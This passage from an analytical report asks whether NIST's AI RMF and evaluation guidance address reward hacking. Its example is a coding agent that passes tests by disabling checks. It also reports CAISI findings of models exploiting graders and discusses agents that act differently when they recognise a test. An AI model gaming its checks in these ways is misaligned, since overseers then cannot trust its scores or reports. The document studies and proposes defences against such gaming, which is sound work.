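The view depends most on MEASURE 2.5, which requires that a system be demonstrated to be valid and reliable. A company can't demonstrate that an agent is valid for repairing software if it isn't, so citing the 70 percent score as evidence for this outcome is a mistake, however carefully the company documents it. The agent also isn't reliable in the AI RMF's sense, because it doesn't perform as required on half of the faults.

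The framework also covers how to respond after a programmer finds the disabled checks. In MANAGE 1.1, NIST asks organizations to determine whether the system "achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives" and whether deployment should proceed. MANAGE 2.4 provides for disengaging or deactivating systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". Both provisions apply to gaming without amendment.

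### How the Playbook treats construct validity and gaming

NIST suggests ways to reach these outcomes in a companion called the AI RMF Playbook. Under MEASURE 2.5, the Playbook's *Measure* section warns that development teams often use proxies for qualities they can't directly observe or measure. Teams can reduce the risk of relying on proxies by demonstrating construct validity. NIST also suggests checking for internal validity, which means that other factors don't influence the relationship being tested. A habit of disabling checks is such a factor, because it raises the pass rate without improving repairs.

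NIST therefore does ask for measurement validity, although it leaves this out of section 3.1. The framework itself also refers to it briefly in MAP 2.3, which includes "construct validation" among the considerations that organizations should identify and document (NIST, 2023). The Playbook's advice on that outcome, reproduced on myctrl.tools, is to document the "identification of constructs and proxy targets". For the coding agent, the company would record "repairing software faults" as the construct and "passing unit tests" as the proxy. Recording both may well lead somebody to ask how an agent could achieve one without the other.

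*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) uses the same pair, describing passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. But NIST's examples of what teams measure by proxy are fairness, hireability, honesty and the propensity to commit a crime. Anyone can check a repaired calendar by looking up two dates, so a software team might not think of a unit test as a proxy. For MEASURE 2.5, NIST also recommends standard software testing, including unit tests, which is normal advice for ordinary software. But a company that follows it for the coding agent without reading the changed code will rely on the same kind of test that the agent has gamed.

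Much of the remaining advice is about detecting change. Under MEASURE 1.2, NIST lists changes in operational settings, data drift and model drift as reasons to reassess metrics. For MEASURE 2.4, it suggests comparing metrics in production with those from before deployment, but this comparison would not detect the problem if the agent disables checks equally often in both settings. Another MEASURE 2.4 suggestion, assessing outputs against newly collected "ground-truth information", would work better. Here that means facts about whether the repairs worked, such as a customer's complaint that two consecutive dates fall on the same weekday.

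NIST's advice on MEASURE 2.3 also depends on ground truth, because NIST suggests measuring false positive and false negative rates against it. Of the 50 faults the agent didn't repair, 20 received a pass, which is a false positive rate of 40 percent. If the company treats the test result as the ground truth, the measured rate is zero. In an appendix to the framework, NIST acknowledges that ground truth for an AI system may not exist or may not be available. Ground truth is available for the calendar, but someone has to obtain it separately from the grader.

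The independent assessors described in MEASURE 1.3 have less reason to want the product to succeed, so they are less likely to overlook a problem. But if they run the same tests, they will also get 70 passes. NIST's recommendation to use measurements that go beyond averages over test cases and focus on "pockets of failures" is more helpful, because it should lead assessors to individual results. However, a disabled check is counted as a success, so assessors looking for failures may not examine it.

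Under MEASURE 4.2, an organization would consult programmers who know what a repair should look like. The Playbook's suggestions for this include asking end users about their satisfaction with the system and their confidence in it. A programmer who reads the changes would find the problem quickly, but a manager who sees only passing tests would probably report being satisfied.

Under MEASURE 2.13, NIST warns that measurement approaches can be "oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance", a warning taken mostly from the framework's chapter on measuring risk. The suggested actions are to review whether metrics can sustain improvements, including the removal of errors, to evaluate their usefulness, to check whether users and affected communities accept them, and to assess how well they identify and measure risks. A careful assessor could look for gaming under several of these actions, but NIST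 does not say to do so. NIST probably knew about the problem when it wrote the Playbook, because the reading list for this outcome includes a 2022 paper by Thomas and Uminsky on reliance on metrics, a later version of the 2020 paper that summarizes four variants of Goodhart's law.

NIST also mentions gaming under MEASURE 2.9, where it advises developers to protect models against "external manipulation such as gaming explanation processes". Under MEASURE 4.3, it proposes that organizations document how they will handle changes in accuracy caused by an adversary or by unrelated changes in the environment. Neither description covers an agent that has learned to disable checks. The Playbook's MEASURE guidance does not use the term "reward hacking" or discuss deception by the system under test.

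### Profiles for generative AI and for agents

NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), published in 2024, applies the framework's outcomes to generative AI. One of its suggested actions, listed under MEASURE 2.5 in myctrl.tools' *Measure 2*, is to avoid extrapolating a system's performance from narrow and unsystematic assessments. A run of 100 tasks under a fixed scoring rule is fairly systematic, so the company could follow this advice and still accept the gamed score.

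Another action, under MEASURE 2.3, is to evaluate claims about a model's capabilities with "empirically validated methods". This applies more directly to the coding agent. To validate the grader empirically, the company would have to compare the grader's verdicts with a sample of real repairs, which could expose the disabled checks. But the action doesn't specify how recent the comparison must be. A grader that was accurate for last year's agents, none of which disabled checks, may not be accurate for this year's.

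UC Berkeley researchers wrote the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, they explain that they aligned parts of their guidance with the subcategories of NIST's four functions. Berkeley also has a profile for AI agents that builds on the AI RMF. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, this profile lists reward hacking among the distinct threats from agents with delegated authority, along with unsupervised execution and self-proliferation.

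This is some evidence for the view, since it shows that people can add reward hacking to guidance based on the AI RMF without waiting for NIST to change the framework. But PPC Land describes reward hacking as a threat from deployed agents, and a company could guard against that threat in production while still accepting a gamed test score as evidence under MEASURE 2.5. So it matters which outcome a profile attaches the warning to. MEASURE 2.13 would be a good place, because it already requires an assessor to check whether the metric works.

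### Condemning a gamed score and finding one

The main objection to this view is that a definition can exclude a result without helping anyone discover it. Suppose the company documents its tests, hires independent assessors, runs the agent on realistic faults and monitors the pass rate after deployment. Even if everyone involved is honest and the file is complete, it could still contain a false statement under MEASURE 2.5 that the agent is valid and reliable. Two-sevenths of the score supporting that statement could come from disabled checks, and no one could tell from the file.

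A defender of this view can fairly answer that somebody should have read the code changes, and in this example an afternoon's reading would probably have been enough. If an assessor picks 10 of the 70 passing runs at random and reads their code changes, the probability that she misses all 20 disabled checks is 50/70 × 49/69 × … × 41/61, or about 2.6 percent.

When gaming is rare, an assessor has to read many more runs to find it. If one pass in 500 came from a disabled check, a sample of 10 passes would include one only about 2 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, she would have to read about 1,500. A rare exploit hardly changes the average score, so missing it may be harmless if the company only wants to know how many faults the agent will repair, but not if a single disabled check could shut down a hospital's appointment system. NIST writes in section 3.1 that measurement should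 take into account that some failures cause greater harm. An assessor could use this to decide how many passing runs to read, but only if she had already thought to read them.

The cause-neutral reading also depends on how the company states its requirements. If the written requirement is a pass rate of at least 65 percent on a benchmark, the agent meets it. The defender will reply that nobody's intended use is passing a benchmark, and the framework supports this reply. In MAP 1.1, NIST asks organizations to understand and document a system's intended purposes. In MAP 1.6, it asks them to elicit requirements from the relevant people, such as "the system shall respect the privacy of its users." A similar requirement for the coding agent would be to repair faults without removing safeguards.

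That requirement is better, but the company still needs a way to check it across thousands of changes. Since people can't read them all, it will probably choose an automated test and a threshold, and the threshold then becomes the working requirement. The definition is still correct, but the people applying it have switched from checking the intended use to checking the metric without noticing. A reminder to compare the two would help them more than a stricter definition of validation.

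### Outcomes in the framework, methods in the guidance

The best reply to these objections is that the AI RMF was not meant to contain such reminders. NIST describes it as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", a catalog of outcomes and approaches for organizations of every size and sector. A rule about reading code changes would not help a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays. On this view, methods for detecting gaming belong in profiles, the Playbook and separate testing guidance, such as the practices CAISI recommends to evaluators.

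The reply is convincing about the wording of the outcomes. Even for security, MEASURE 2.7 calls only for organizations to evaluate and document a system's security and resilience, and it does not list possible attacks. It would therefore be odd to expect MEASURE 2.5 to list exploits.

The reply does less to explain why the framework has so little about gaming, because NIST does name causes in its explanatory text. The section on security lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models and data. An appendix lists 14 ways AI risks are new or greater compared with those of traditional software, such as stale datasets and drift, but none of them involves a system exploiting its own test. Gaming appears only as a single word in a list of ways that metrics can go wrong. NIST could add a sentence or two about it without making the framework more prescriptive.

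Organizations can also skip guidance. The Playbook and the framework are both voluntary. NIST says users may choose Playbook suggestions according to their needs and interests, and organizations may also select among the framework's categories and subcategories. A company that leaves out MEASURE 2.13 and never opens an agent profile may therefore miss the warnings about gamed metrics and reward hacking. Guidance is easier to change, however. When NIST released the framework, it said it would update the Playbook frequently and review comments on it twice a year. It now plans to update the Playbook after it revises the AI RMF, so updates to the advice on gaming may have to wait for that revision.

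Even with good guidance, the company can't decide from the definition whether to correct the test or the agent, because the definition establishes only that the score fails to validate the agent, not why. If a tester typed the wrong weekday, she can correct the test once and run it again. If the agent disables checks, the company can make the grader restore them, but an agent shaped by training to raise its pass rate may find another way to pass.

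## The view that the failure is a defect in the test

A simpler answer to the company's question is to correct the test. An agent can pass by disabling a check only if the test accepts a disabled check. On this view, a gamed score reveals a defect in the test. No single document argues for the view at length. The case here combines guidance from NIST with remarks by people who build benchmarks, many of whom write as if the view were true.

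### The case for blaming the test

In the calendar example, the grader worked as written and accurately reported that the unit tests passed. People took this to mean that the calendar was repaired, but the tests were written in a way that let them pass without that being true, before any agent ran. According to NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, tasks and scoring functions have to capture the evaluator's intent and "resist gaming or subversion" by the models under test. If resisting gaming is part of a test's purpose, a test that an agent games is defective.

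Benchmark designers often accept that the failure is a defect in the test. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through one known vulnerability, and the grader checks whether the attack had a specified effect, such as making the server unresponsive. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o got the point without using the vulnerability, by sending endless random data until the server stopped responding. The designers responded by revising the benchmark. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by ddkang, explains that they had to stop agents from succeeding through shortcuts or through legitimate routes that the scoring did not capture. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* sets a stricter norm, under which designers should be highly confident that a task has no solution except the intended one, or at least no easier one.

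Blaming the test keeps responsibility with people. A company can ask the test's designer why she let it accept disabled checks, and she can change the test. No one has to establish what the agent wanted or understood. An engineer can find out whether the grader accepts a disabled check by disabling the check by hand and running the tests, without using an AI system.

CAISI's results on CVE-Bench also favour this view. At least five models from two developers bypassed the intended vulnerability, and several of them did so on the same few tasks. The most likely explanation for this overlap is a weakness in those tasks.

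### How CAISI repaired its own tests

NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, a companion to Hamin and Edelman's study, describes what CAISI changed after finding these cases. Some agents had used the internet to find published solutions, but agents most often used it to install software packages. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. In cybersecurity evaluations, it still allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents there also consulted documentation, as a human might. An offline test may understate what an agent can do at a company, where it will probably have internet access.

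CAISI also learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they had run SWE-bench Verified offline, while CAISI ran it online. The benchmark's documentation did not make clear which setting was preferred. CAISI therefore suggests that benchmark designers publish what an agent may use and which rules its instructions should contain.

Other repairs protect the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader restores the original unit tests before running them, so agents that edited those tests gained nothing. Evaluators can also delete files and version histories that reveal the answer, and add scoring checks that the agent does not know about. If the visible test uses February 29, 2024, and a hidden one uses February 29, 2028, an agent that wrote a special rule for 2024 will fail the hidden test. An agent that disabled the check will also fail if the hidden test compares the weekday with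 the correct one.

CAISI also rewrote some of its instructions. Its old CVE-Bench prompt told agents not to look up additional information about the vulnerability, although human researchers often download the source code of the software they study. The prompt also did not require agents to use the named vulnerability. The new prompt allows agents to consult the source code, prohibits looking up exploit code, and warns that causing the effect without using that vulnerability counts as a failure. NIST advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. Otherwise, two models' scores may differ partly because the models handle an ambiguous instruction differently.

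Evaluators then have to enforce the rules. If violations are rare, NIST suggests discarding the offending runs. If they are common, it suggests using a language model as an additional judge that marks those runs as failures. The choice affects the score. If an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks and 20 of those passes break the rules, discarding those 20 runs leaves 50 passes in 80 runs, or 62.5 percent. Scoring them as failures gives 50 percent, the share of faults the agent repaired.

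To find violations, CAISI built a tool that uses language models to review transcripts. CAISI began with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged too much, and people then checked the flags and refined the criteria. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI told them the intended solution and gave them examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI also combined the judgments of several models because individual models sometimes made mistakes.

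Transcript review changes what the test measures. A unit test records only whether the code passed, while an automated reviewer can also assess how the agent made it pass. But the reviewer may have gaps of its own, so designers have to check it against human judgment too.

### Two drafts and an international document

NIST's newer guidance is broader than CAISI's practices, which deal with particular exploits. On January 30, 2026, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists its three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. No final version had appeared by early October.

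Defining the objective first has the same benefit as recording a construct and its proxy, which the Playbook recommends. The draft's advice on protocol covers how an evaluator presents tasks, sets limits and scores answers. dcod.ch's *Agents IA* (2026) mentions one such limit, a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes). A shared budget makes comparisons fairer and presumably limits how long an agent can search for a loophole.

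According to dcod.ch, the draft recommends canary strings to prevent cheating or contamination. These are unique sequences of characters that help an evaluator check whether a model saw the test questions during training. A canary string would not reveal that an agent disables checks on questions it has never seen.

CAISI took comments on the draft until March 31 but does not plan to publish them, so the available ones are those the commenters released themselves. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models. The researchers ask NIST to measure reliability as well as accuracy, and they recommend several runs per task. They do not discuss gaming, and an agent that disables the check in all five of their runs would look perfectly consistent. They also recommend releasing transcripts so that auditors can check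 them against predefined constraints, which could expose the agent if those constraints prohibited removing checks.

The draft that followed in August, NIST AI 200-2, is less about individual tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing assessments that use "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on the concepts an organization wants to measure. A company could use this method to combine unit tests, a programmer's review and customers' complaints, so that one gamed metric would not decide the result. The abstract does not mention gaming. NIST asked commenters which kinds of testing the framework fails to address adequately and how it should define validation and related terms, and a commenter could have raised gaming in response to either question. NIST has not released a final version.

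The clearest warning is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 document from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It states that models may exploit loopholes to score highly "without genuinely solving the task". One of its examples is disabling or removing failing test assertions, which is what the calendar agent did. The remedies it lists include cutting off internet access when a task does not need it, isolating the test environment, and using language models to scan transcripts for cheating.

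The warning is in a section called "Debug the evaluation", along with misconfigured servers and formatting errors, which fits the view that gaming is a bug in the test. But the network excludes agentic evaluations from the document's scope, even though most of the document's examples of gaming require an agent with tools. It does say that many of the practices apply to agentic evaluations. The document also excludes advice on building new tests, so evaluators who follow it will often depend on others to close loopholes in the scoring.

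The network's general advice is more useful against disabled checks than some of its specific advice. It tells evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample, which should expose the false passes if the sample is large enough. But its advice on reading transcripts emphasizes failed runs and anomalous outputs. Like the Playbook's advice on "pockets of failures", this can lead an evaluator to miss a gamed run.

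The network also warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily and away from the ones they care about. This supports the view that people create the gap. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent writes maintainable code may settle for unit tests because they are easy to run, so the gap exists before any agent exploits the tests.

Another recommendation is meant to keep evaluators themselves from overfitting. They should try out prompts on two to five items, tune settings on 70 to 80 percent, and report results from a separate 20 to 30 percent. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the network notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

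### Blind data and an exploited scoring rule

NIST has also started to withhold test data from developers. A road map dated July 24 (NIST, 2026) describes its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), in which volunteers submit models and NIST tests them on blind data in a sequestered environment. One stated purpose is to prevent train/test contamination, in which a model trains on data that evaluators later use to test it. AITE began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and video events, and warns that results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks.

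The same concern about contamination led Scale AI and CAISSI to hold out the data for DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy said that models overfit to widely distributed tests.

Blind data is a good remedy for contamination, but like any fresh data, it does not prevent an exploit that works on every item. Suppose 5 percent of the clips in a hidden video test contain an event and the metric is plain accuracy. A model that always reports "no event" scores 95 percent, even if no developer has seen the clips. A better metric would prevent this.

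Removing contamination alone can even make a comparison worse. Suppose agent A repairs 50 of 100 public faults and gets 20 more passes by disabling checks, while agent B repairs 55 and gets 15 more passes by recalling published fixes from its training. Both score 70. On 100 blind faults of the same kind, B cannot recall the fixes, so its score drops to 55, which accurately reflects the number it repairs. A still disables checks and scores 70. A company comparing the two scores would now choose A, even though it repairs fewer faults.

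AITE's road map does not mention models that exploit the scoring. NIST supplies the scoring and runs the tests itself, which should at least make the scorer harder to alter. The public leaderboard could still give developers enough feedback to overfit if NIST allowed unlimited submissions.

The table below matches the remedies to the four ways a score can lose its meaning. "Yes" means a remedy can prevent or expose the problem, at least in the cases stated.

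| Remedy | Overfitting to a reused test set | Exploiting the scoring rule | Reaching the answer or scorer | Behaving differently when a test is recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | No | No | Yes, for answers online | No |
| Restoring test files and deleting leaked answers | No | No | Yes, for files that evaluators know about | No |
| Hidden scoring checks | Partly, while they stay hidden | Partly, especially for hard-coded answers | No | No |
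| Stated rules, with violations scored as failures | No | Yes, if a rule covers the exploit and a reviewer sees it | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Transcript review | No | Yes, if the transcript shows it | Yes, if the transcript shows it | Only if the transcript shows it |
| Defining the construct first | No | Indirectly, by showing where the metric differs from it | No | No |
| Separate tuning and final test data | Yes, for the evaluator's own tuning | No | No | No |
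| Blind data | Yes, unless leaderboard feedback leaks too much | No | Yes, for the answers | No |
| Test conditions close to ordinary use | No | No | No | Partly |

The last column is the weakest. The international network advises evaluators to report any sign that a model recognizes a test, but adds that a model may recognize a test without saying so.

### Wrong answer keys and loopholes

Some failures are only test defects. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that correctly and confidently solves a task loses the point and also looks overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, measures of how well agents predict their own failures improved for almost every agent. No agent had exploited anything, and the remedy was to correct the key.

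A loophole is different because its effect depends on the system under test. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by removing checks or adding special rules for the tests. It found no such cases for GPT-5, o3, Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528, though its tool may have missed some. On this evidence, the loopholes raised only o4-mini's score, by about 1 percentage point. An evaluator can count wrong answer keys once and use the count for every later model, but has to count exploited loopholes separately for each model.

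Optimization can also find weaknesses that an ordinary inspection misses. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 hits a particular loophole. A designer who tries 100 approaches has a 99 percent chance of missing it, while an agent trained on a million attempts will be rewarded for using it an average of 100 times. The designer may have missed the loophole despite being careful by any reasonable standard.

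A defender of the defect view can reply that software engineers have long faced the same problem. Attackers search programs for weaknesses, and engineers still call those weaknesses vulnerabilities in the program and repair them. This reply is persuasive, but it means that benchmark designers have to take more care. Before releasing a benchmark, they should probably let capable agents search it for shortcuts, as well as check that an honest solution passes.

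The defect may also be in another test, since an agent trained on a developer's faulty reward can learn to disable checks. People are still responsible, but the evaluator cannot correct the developer's reward and can only stop her own test from accepting the result.

Changing the test is also not always the best remedy. Poolside, a model developer, argues in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that once an agent has enough possible actions, locking down its environment matters less than clearer instructions and penalties in training. Retraining makes sense when the agent has disabled checks, and it could help the company after deployment, when there is no grader to repair. It is the wrong remedy for an incorrect answer key, because it would teach the agent to give the wrong answer. The defect view explains why the score was wrong, but it does not show that repairing the test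 is enough.

### Gaps in every test, and tolerances

Irregular's standard, that a task should have no easier solution than the intended one, is difficult to meet. For any finite list of test dates, a programmer can write a calendar program that gives the right weekday for those dates and Monday for all others. Adding dates makes the program longer but doesn't rule it out. Software repair is even more open-ended, because maintainers may reject a change for reasons nobody wrote down. If every finite test of such a task has gaps, every test is defective by this standard, and calling a test defective no longer distinguishes bad tests from good ones.

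An engineer would reply that no instrument is perfect. A manufacturer of bolts specifies how far a diameter may deviate and rejects bolts outside that tolerance. A test designer can do something similar by checking a calendar on n hidden dates drawn at random. A calendar that is wrong on a fraction p of all dates passes with probability (1 − p)^n. If n is 300, a calendar that is wrong on at least 1 percent of dates has at most a 4.9 percent chance of passing, though a calendar that passes may still contain errors. The designer can then call a test defective if it does not meet the tolerance she needs.

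The reply also holds when the agent can make a limited number of attempts. If an agent submits 1,000 calendars, each wrong on 1 percent of dates, about 49 will pass on average. Raising the number of hidden dates to 986, about three times as many, lowers the chance that even one passes to below 5 percent, provided the agent gets no feedback between submissions. That is a modest increase for an automated test.

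Choosing what the tolerance applies to is harder. Suppose the agent has disabled the check, and the calendar is wrong only on February 29. In an ordinary four-year cycle, that is one date in 1,461, well within a tolerance of 1 percent, and the calendar passes a test of 300 random dates about 81 percent of the time. Yet it still has the fault the agent was supposed to repair. A sensible designer would include February 29 in the test because a user reported it, but might not think to test for every other fault that the missing check used to catch.

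The acceptable error also depends on what people do with the result. The Princeton researchers point out that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets based on the consequences of failure. They suggest that 90 percent accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but too low for one that works alone. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to address evaluation for certification. An insurer may reasonably accept less error than a researcher comparing prototypes.

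Setting a tolerance for grader gaming requires an upper bound on its rate, and CAISI's figures so far are only lower bounds. Hamin and Edelman report that grader gaming led to a successful solution in at least 0.2 percent of their SWE-bench Verified logs and at least 4.8 percent of those from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. If 0.2 percent were the full rate, an evaluator could ignore it when comparing agents ten points apart, but the full rate may be higher.

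An evaluator could put an upper bound on how often gaming affects an agent's passes by having programmers read 300 randomly chosen passing runs. If they found no gaming, and would have recognized it, she could be 95 percent confident that it affected less than 1 percent of that agent's passes. Hamin and Edelman warn that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat, so she would need a new sample for each new model, even if the test stayed the same.

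## The view that the definitions assume a system that does not respond to being measured

NIST's definitions can be criticized for assuming a system that does not respond to being measured. A bolt manufacturer who has shown that her gauge works doesn't have to show it again when the next batch of bolts is stronger, but an evaluator of AI agents may have to recheck a test, because a more capable agent can find a way around one that measured earlier agents well. No single document makes this criticism in full, so this section reconstructs it from the wording of the definitions and the theory of educational and psychological testing.

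### Why a test result carries over to use

An engineer takes 50 bolts at random from a batch of 10,000, loads each to 20 kilonewtons, and finds that all of them hold. She concludes that the rest will hold the same load in a bridge. Her conclusion assumes that the sample resembles the batch, which random selection makes likely. It also assumes that a bolt will behave in the bridge as it did on the test rig. That is reasonable for steel bolts, because their strength depends on their shape and composition and not on whether anyone is measuring them.

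The definition of reliability that NIST borrowed comes from testing equipment such as pumps. An assessor could count "being under test" among the definition's "given conditions", but people who test pumps have no reason to, because a pump does not respond to being measured.

The engineer's second assumption no longer holds under optimization. Once a developer has rewarded an agent for passing unit tests, the tests partly cause the agent's behaviour. The evidence that passing tests correlates with repairing software came from agents that had not been trained this way.

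Such evidence can quickly become outdated. In the earlier training example, the agent passed 43 of 100 attempts, 38 of them with real repairs, so the odds that a pass was a real repair were 38 to 5, or 7.6 to 1. Each round of training on passing attempts divides these odds by 2.5, because disabling a check always succeeds while an attempt at a real repair succeeds 40 percent of the time. After k rounds, the odds are 7.6/2.5ᵏ. They fall to 1.2 to 1 after two rounds and about 0.5 to 1 after three, so a pass is then more likely to be false than real. After five rounds, about 7 percent of passes are real repairs.

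Suppose the company had checked its grader once, before the training, by asking programmers to read several hundred passes. They would have correctly found that about 88 percent were real repairs. Five rounds later, that figure would overstate the share of real repairs by a factor of 12, even though nobody had changed the tests.

The definitions of validation and reliability give the company no way to determine when its evidence went out of date. In MEASURE 1.2, NIST does ask organizations to reassess their metrics regularly. But "regularly" suggests fixed intervals of time, and here the evidence goes out of date with rounds of training, which may take a day or a year.

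Retraining changes the product, so the company has to validate it again. The usual way to renew the evidence about the agent is to repeat the accepted test, which in this example gives a pass rate of 90 percent. But the company also has to renew its evidence about the test itself, which quality engineers don't normally do when only the product has changed.

The cause-neutral reading holds despite this argument, since an expired test result confirms nothing. But the definition still leaves out that training on a metric is itself a reason to distrust old evidence about that metric, which is the fact an assessor most needs.

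### Test theory for subjects that respond

Psychologists and educators could never assume that their subjects would not respond to being measured. In their 1963 handbook on experimental design, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley called a measurement reactive when testing changes behaviour instead of only recording it. Their example was a weight-control study, where the first weigh-in may lead people to lose weight even without the treatment.

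Researchers can estimate a reactive effect by testing only some of the subjects beforehand. A developer could adapt this design by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one rewarded for passing unit tests and the other for programmers' approval. Suppose 60 percent of the first copy's passing patches are real repairs, compared with 95 percent of the second copy's. The 35-point gap is an estimate of how much the choice of reward has reduced the tests' validity. The design requires a second training run, which is expensive for large models.

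Campbell later extended the idea from experiments to institutions. Campbell's law, from a 1979 paper, holds that the more a quantitative indicator is used for social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it monitors. He described contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' gains on a test, and who taught the pupils answers to test items. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence but lost this value once the scores became the goal, which makes a test's validity depend on how teachers teach.

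A test can lose validity without anyone cheating. In 1991, Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard reported on a school district that had replaced one standardized test with another. Average third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered within four years. When the researchers gave some pupils the old test again, scores on it had fallen by roughly the same amount. Much of the gain was specific to whichever test the district was using.

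The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose work on validity became standard in the field, used the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. He called one form of it "construct-irrelevant easiness", which occurs when clues in a task let some people answer correctly in a way unrelated to the construct. A disabled check fits this description closely. In the M = U + E model, its effect on the score belongs to the part of E that repeats on a retest.

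Messick also wanted validation to cover the consequences of using a score. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI. They ask, for instance, whether emphasizing olympiad mathematics problems leads developers to neglect other reasoning skills. They also warn that if a benchmark doesn't capture the capability developers care about, further training may amount to "teaching to the test".

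*Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, turns much of this theory into rules. Two of them are directly relevant to the coding agent. If a test's publisher claims that coaching hardly affects scores, the publisher should document how much scores change with coaching. If an interpretation of a score depends on how test takers reach their answers, there should be evidence about those processes. The second rule matters here because a pass counts as a repair only if the agent got it by repairing something. Transcripts can supply evidence of how the agent passed, which is a reason to treat transcript review as part of validation as well as a way to catch cheating.

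Salaudeen and colleagues cite Borsboom and colleagues (2004) as dissenters from Messick's broad notion of validity. Borsboom and colleagues held that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The gamed test is also invalid by this definition, because repair skill did not cause the 20 false passes. The argument about responsive subjects therefore doesn't depend on whether consequences are part of validity.

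### How much of this the AI RMF imports

NIST adopted some of validity theory. MAP 2.3 includes construct validation, and NIST warns that metrics "may inadvertently reflect factors unrelated to the underlying impact", which is close to construct-irrelevant variance. Its warning that people may come to rely on measurements in unexpected ways resembles Messick's concern with consequences. NIST also acknowledges that latent risks may increase "as AI systems adapt and evolve".

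But these warnings appear in a discussion of how institutions measure risk and harm. Custis (2022), in *Comments for 2nd draft of the NIST AI RMF*, had asked for such a caution because organizations may bend impact metrics to their bureaucratic needs. The published framework contains similar ideas, though it isn't clear that her comment was the source. Here the organization games the metric, as in Campbell's law, and the AI system is still a passive object that the organization measures.

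The rules about coaching and response processes have no clear counterpart among the MEASURE outcomes. Under MEASURE 2.9, organizations should explain the model and interpret its output, but the stated purpose is responsible use and governance. An organization could explain an agent's output to its users without checking whether the agent's passes came from repairs. No MEASURE outcome lists training on a metric as a reason to reassess that metric.

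More recent work at NIST is closer to test theory. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman write for CAISI that many evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid". Their list of open questions includes construct validity, generalization beyond the test setting, and overlap between training and test data, but not gaming. They call the list non-exhaustive, and CAISI has studied cheating elsewhere, so the omission is weak evidence that anyone at NIST overlooked the problem. It does suggest that NIST's staff can discuss validity at length without treating the system's response to the test as a separate topic.

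Keller and colleagues ask when a model's reasoning and hidden activations (the numbers it computes internally between input and output) allow more reliable measurements than its outputs alone. This question concerns response processes, meaning how the model arrives at its answers. Answering it could help an evaluator distinguish a real fix from a trick that produces the same test result.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

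Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent for a product that responded to its test. To certify a car in the United States, a technician drives it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. The Volkswagen cars could legally emit at most 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. In a notice of violation dated September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged that software in about 482,000 of them detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but the software reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

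Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars with portable instruments on board. In their 2014 report, two Volkswagens that had met the standard in the laboratory exceeded it on the road. One emitted 15 to 35 times the standard, or roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times.

Another thousand runs on the rollers would have produced the same pass, and an agent that works carefully only when it can recognize a test would likewise keep passing however often the test was repeated.

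US law already had the sort of separate rule that this view recommends. In addition to limiting emissions, it prohibited defeat devices, which are, roughly, components or software that weaken emission controls under normal driving conditions, and it required manufacturers to disclose devices that adjust the controls. Because of the prohibition, Volkswagen could not defend itself by pointing to its laboratory results. But the software was discovered through measurements outside the laboratory, not through the prohibition, which had existed for decades.

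The European Union, which had started work on a road test before the scandal, began requiring one for new car models in September 2017. The car is driven for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways while carrying portable instruments. On the road, diesel cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, and new models from 2020 could emit 1.43 times the limit. The laboratory test remained in place. Regulators accepted a looser limit in exchange for conditions closer to ordinary use, which may be sensible for evaluators of AI agents too.

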